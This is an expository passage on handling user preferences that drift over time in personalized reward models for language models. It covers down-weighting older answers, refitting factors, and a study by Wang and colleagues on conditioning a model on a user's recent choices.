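The low-rank assumption can still hold if Ana wants detailed answers in January and brief ones in June. We can give her a separate row in the reward matrix for each month, and these rows don't raise the rank as long as her new taste is another mixture of the same factors. But her January choices are misleading evidence of her weights in June. If we count all her choices equally, her estimated weight on detail may come out near zero, which is wrong for both months.

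The simplest remedy is to give older answers less weight, at a rate that depends on how fast people change. Suppose a user's preference for a factor typically changes by 0.1 between one answer and the next, which adds up to about 1 over 100 answers. If each answer provides the most information that a random question can, the best estimate is never more precise than about 20 answers would give for a user who doesn't change, however many answers the service collects. By the earlier rule, a factor would then be worth including only if its contribution to the reward gap had a variance of at least 0.2.

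A taste that no combination of the existing factors can express requires a new factor. For example, users might grow tired of a phrase that chatbots overuse, although nobody minded it when the developer fitted the factors. Refitting the weights can't capture this change, so the developer has to refit the factors on recent data and perhaps find features that detect the phrase.

In their work on dynamic preferences, Wang and colleagues instead train a language model on the same scenario under two opposing preferences, such as taking risks and avoiding them, so that it can follow either. At inference, they put the user's recent choices in the prompt, and the model infers what the user wants now. Because nothing about the user is stored in fixed weights, a new history immediately changes the model's behaviour.

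In one test, a language model with three billion parameters was told which of two conflicting preferences to follow, then chose among options in a scenario. Ordinary training on one side of each conflict gave 85 per cent accuracy for that side and 35 per cent for the other. Ordinary training on both sides gave 85 and 74 per cent, and Wang and colleagues' paired training gave 88 and 82 per cent, so most of the improvement came from including both sides in the data.

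These tests show that one model can follow opposing preferences on request, but they don't measure how often real people change their minds. That would require asking the same people again after a delay. Suppose, as in the earlier length example, that people asked the same question a day apart give the same answer 82 per cent of the time. If agreement falls to 70 per cent after six months, about 19 per cent of people have reversed their taste. If it stays at 82 per cent, the inconsistency is noise, and giving old answers less weight would waste useful data.
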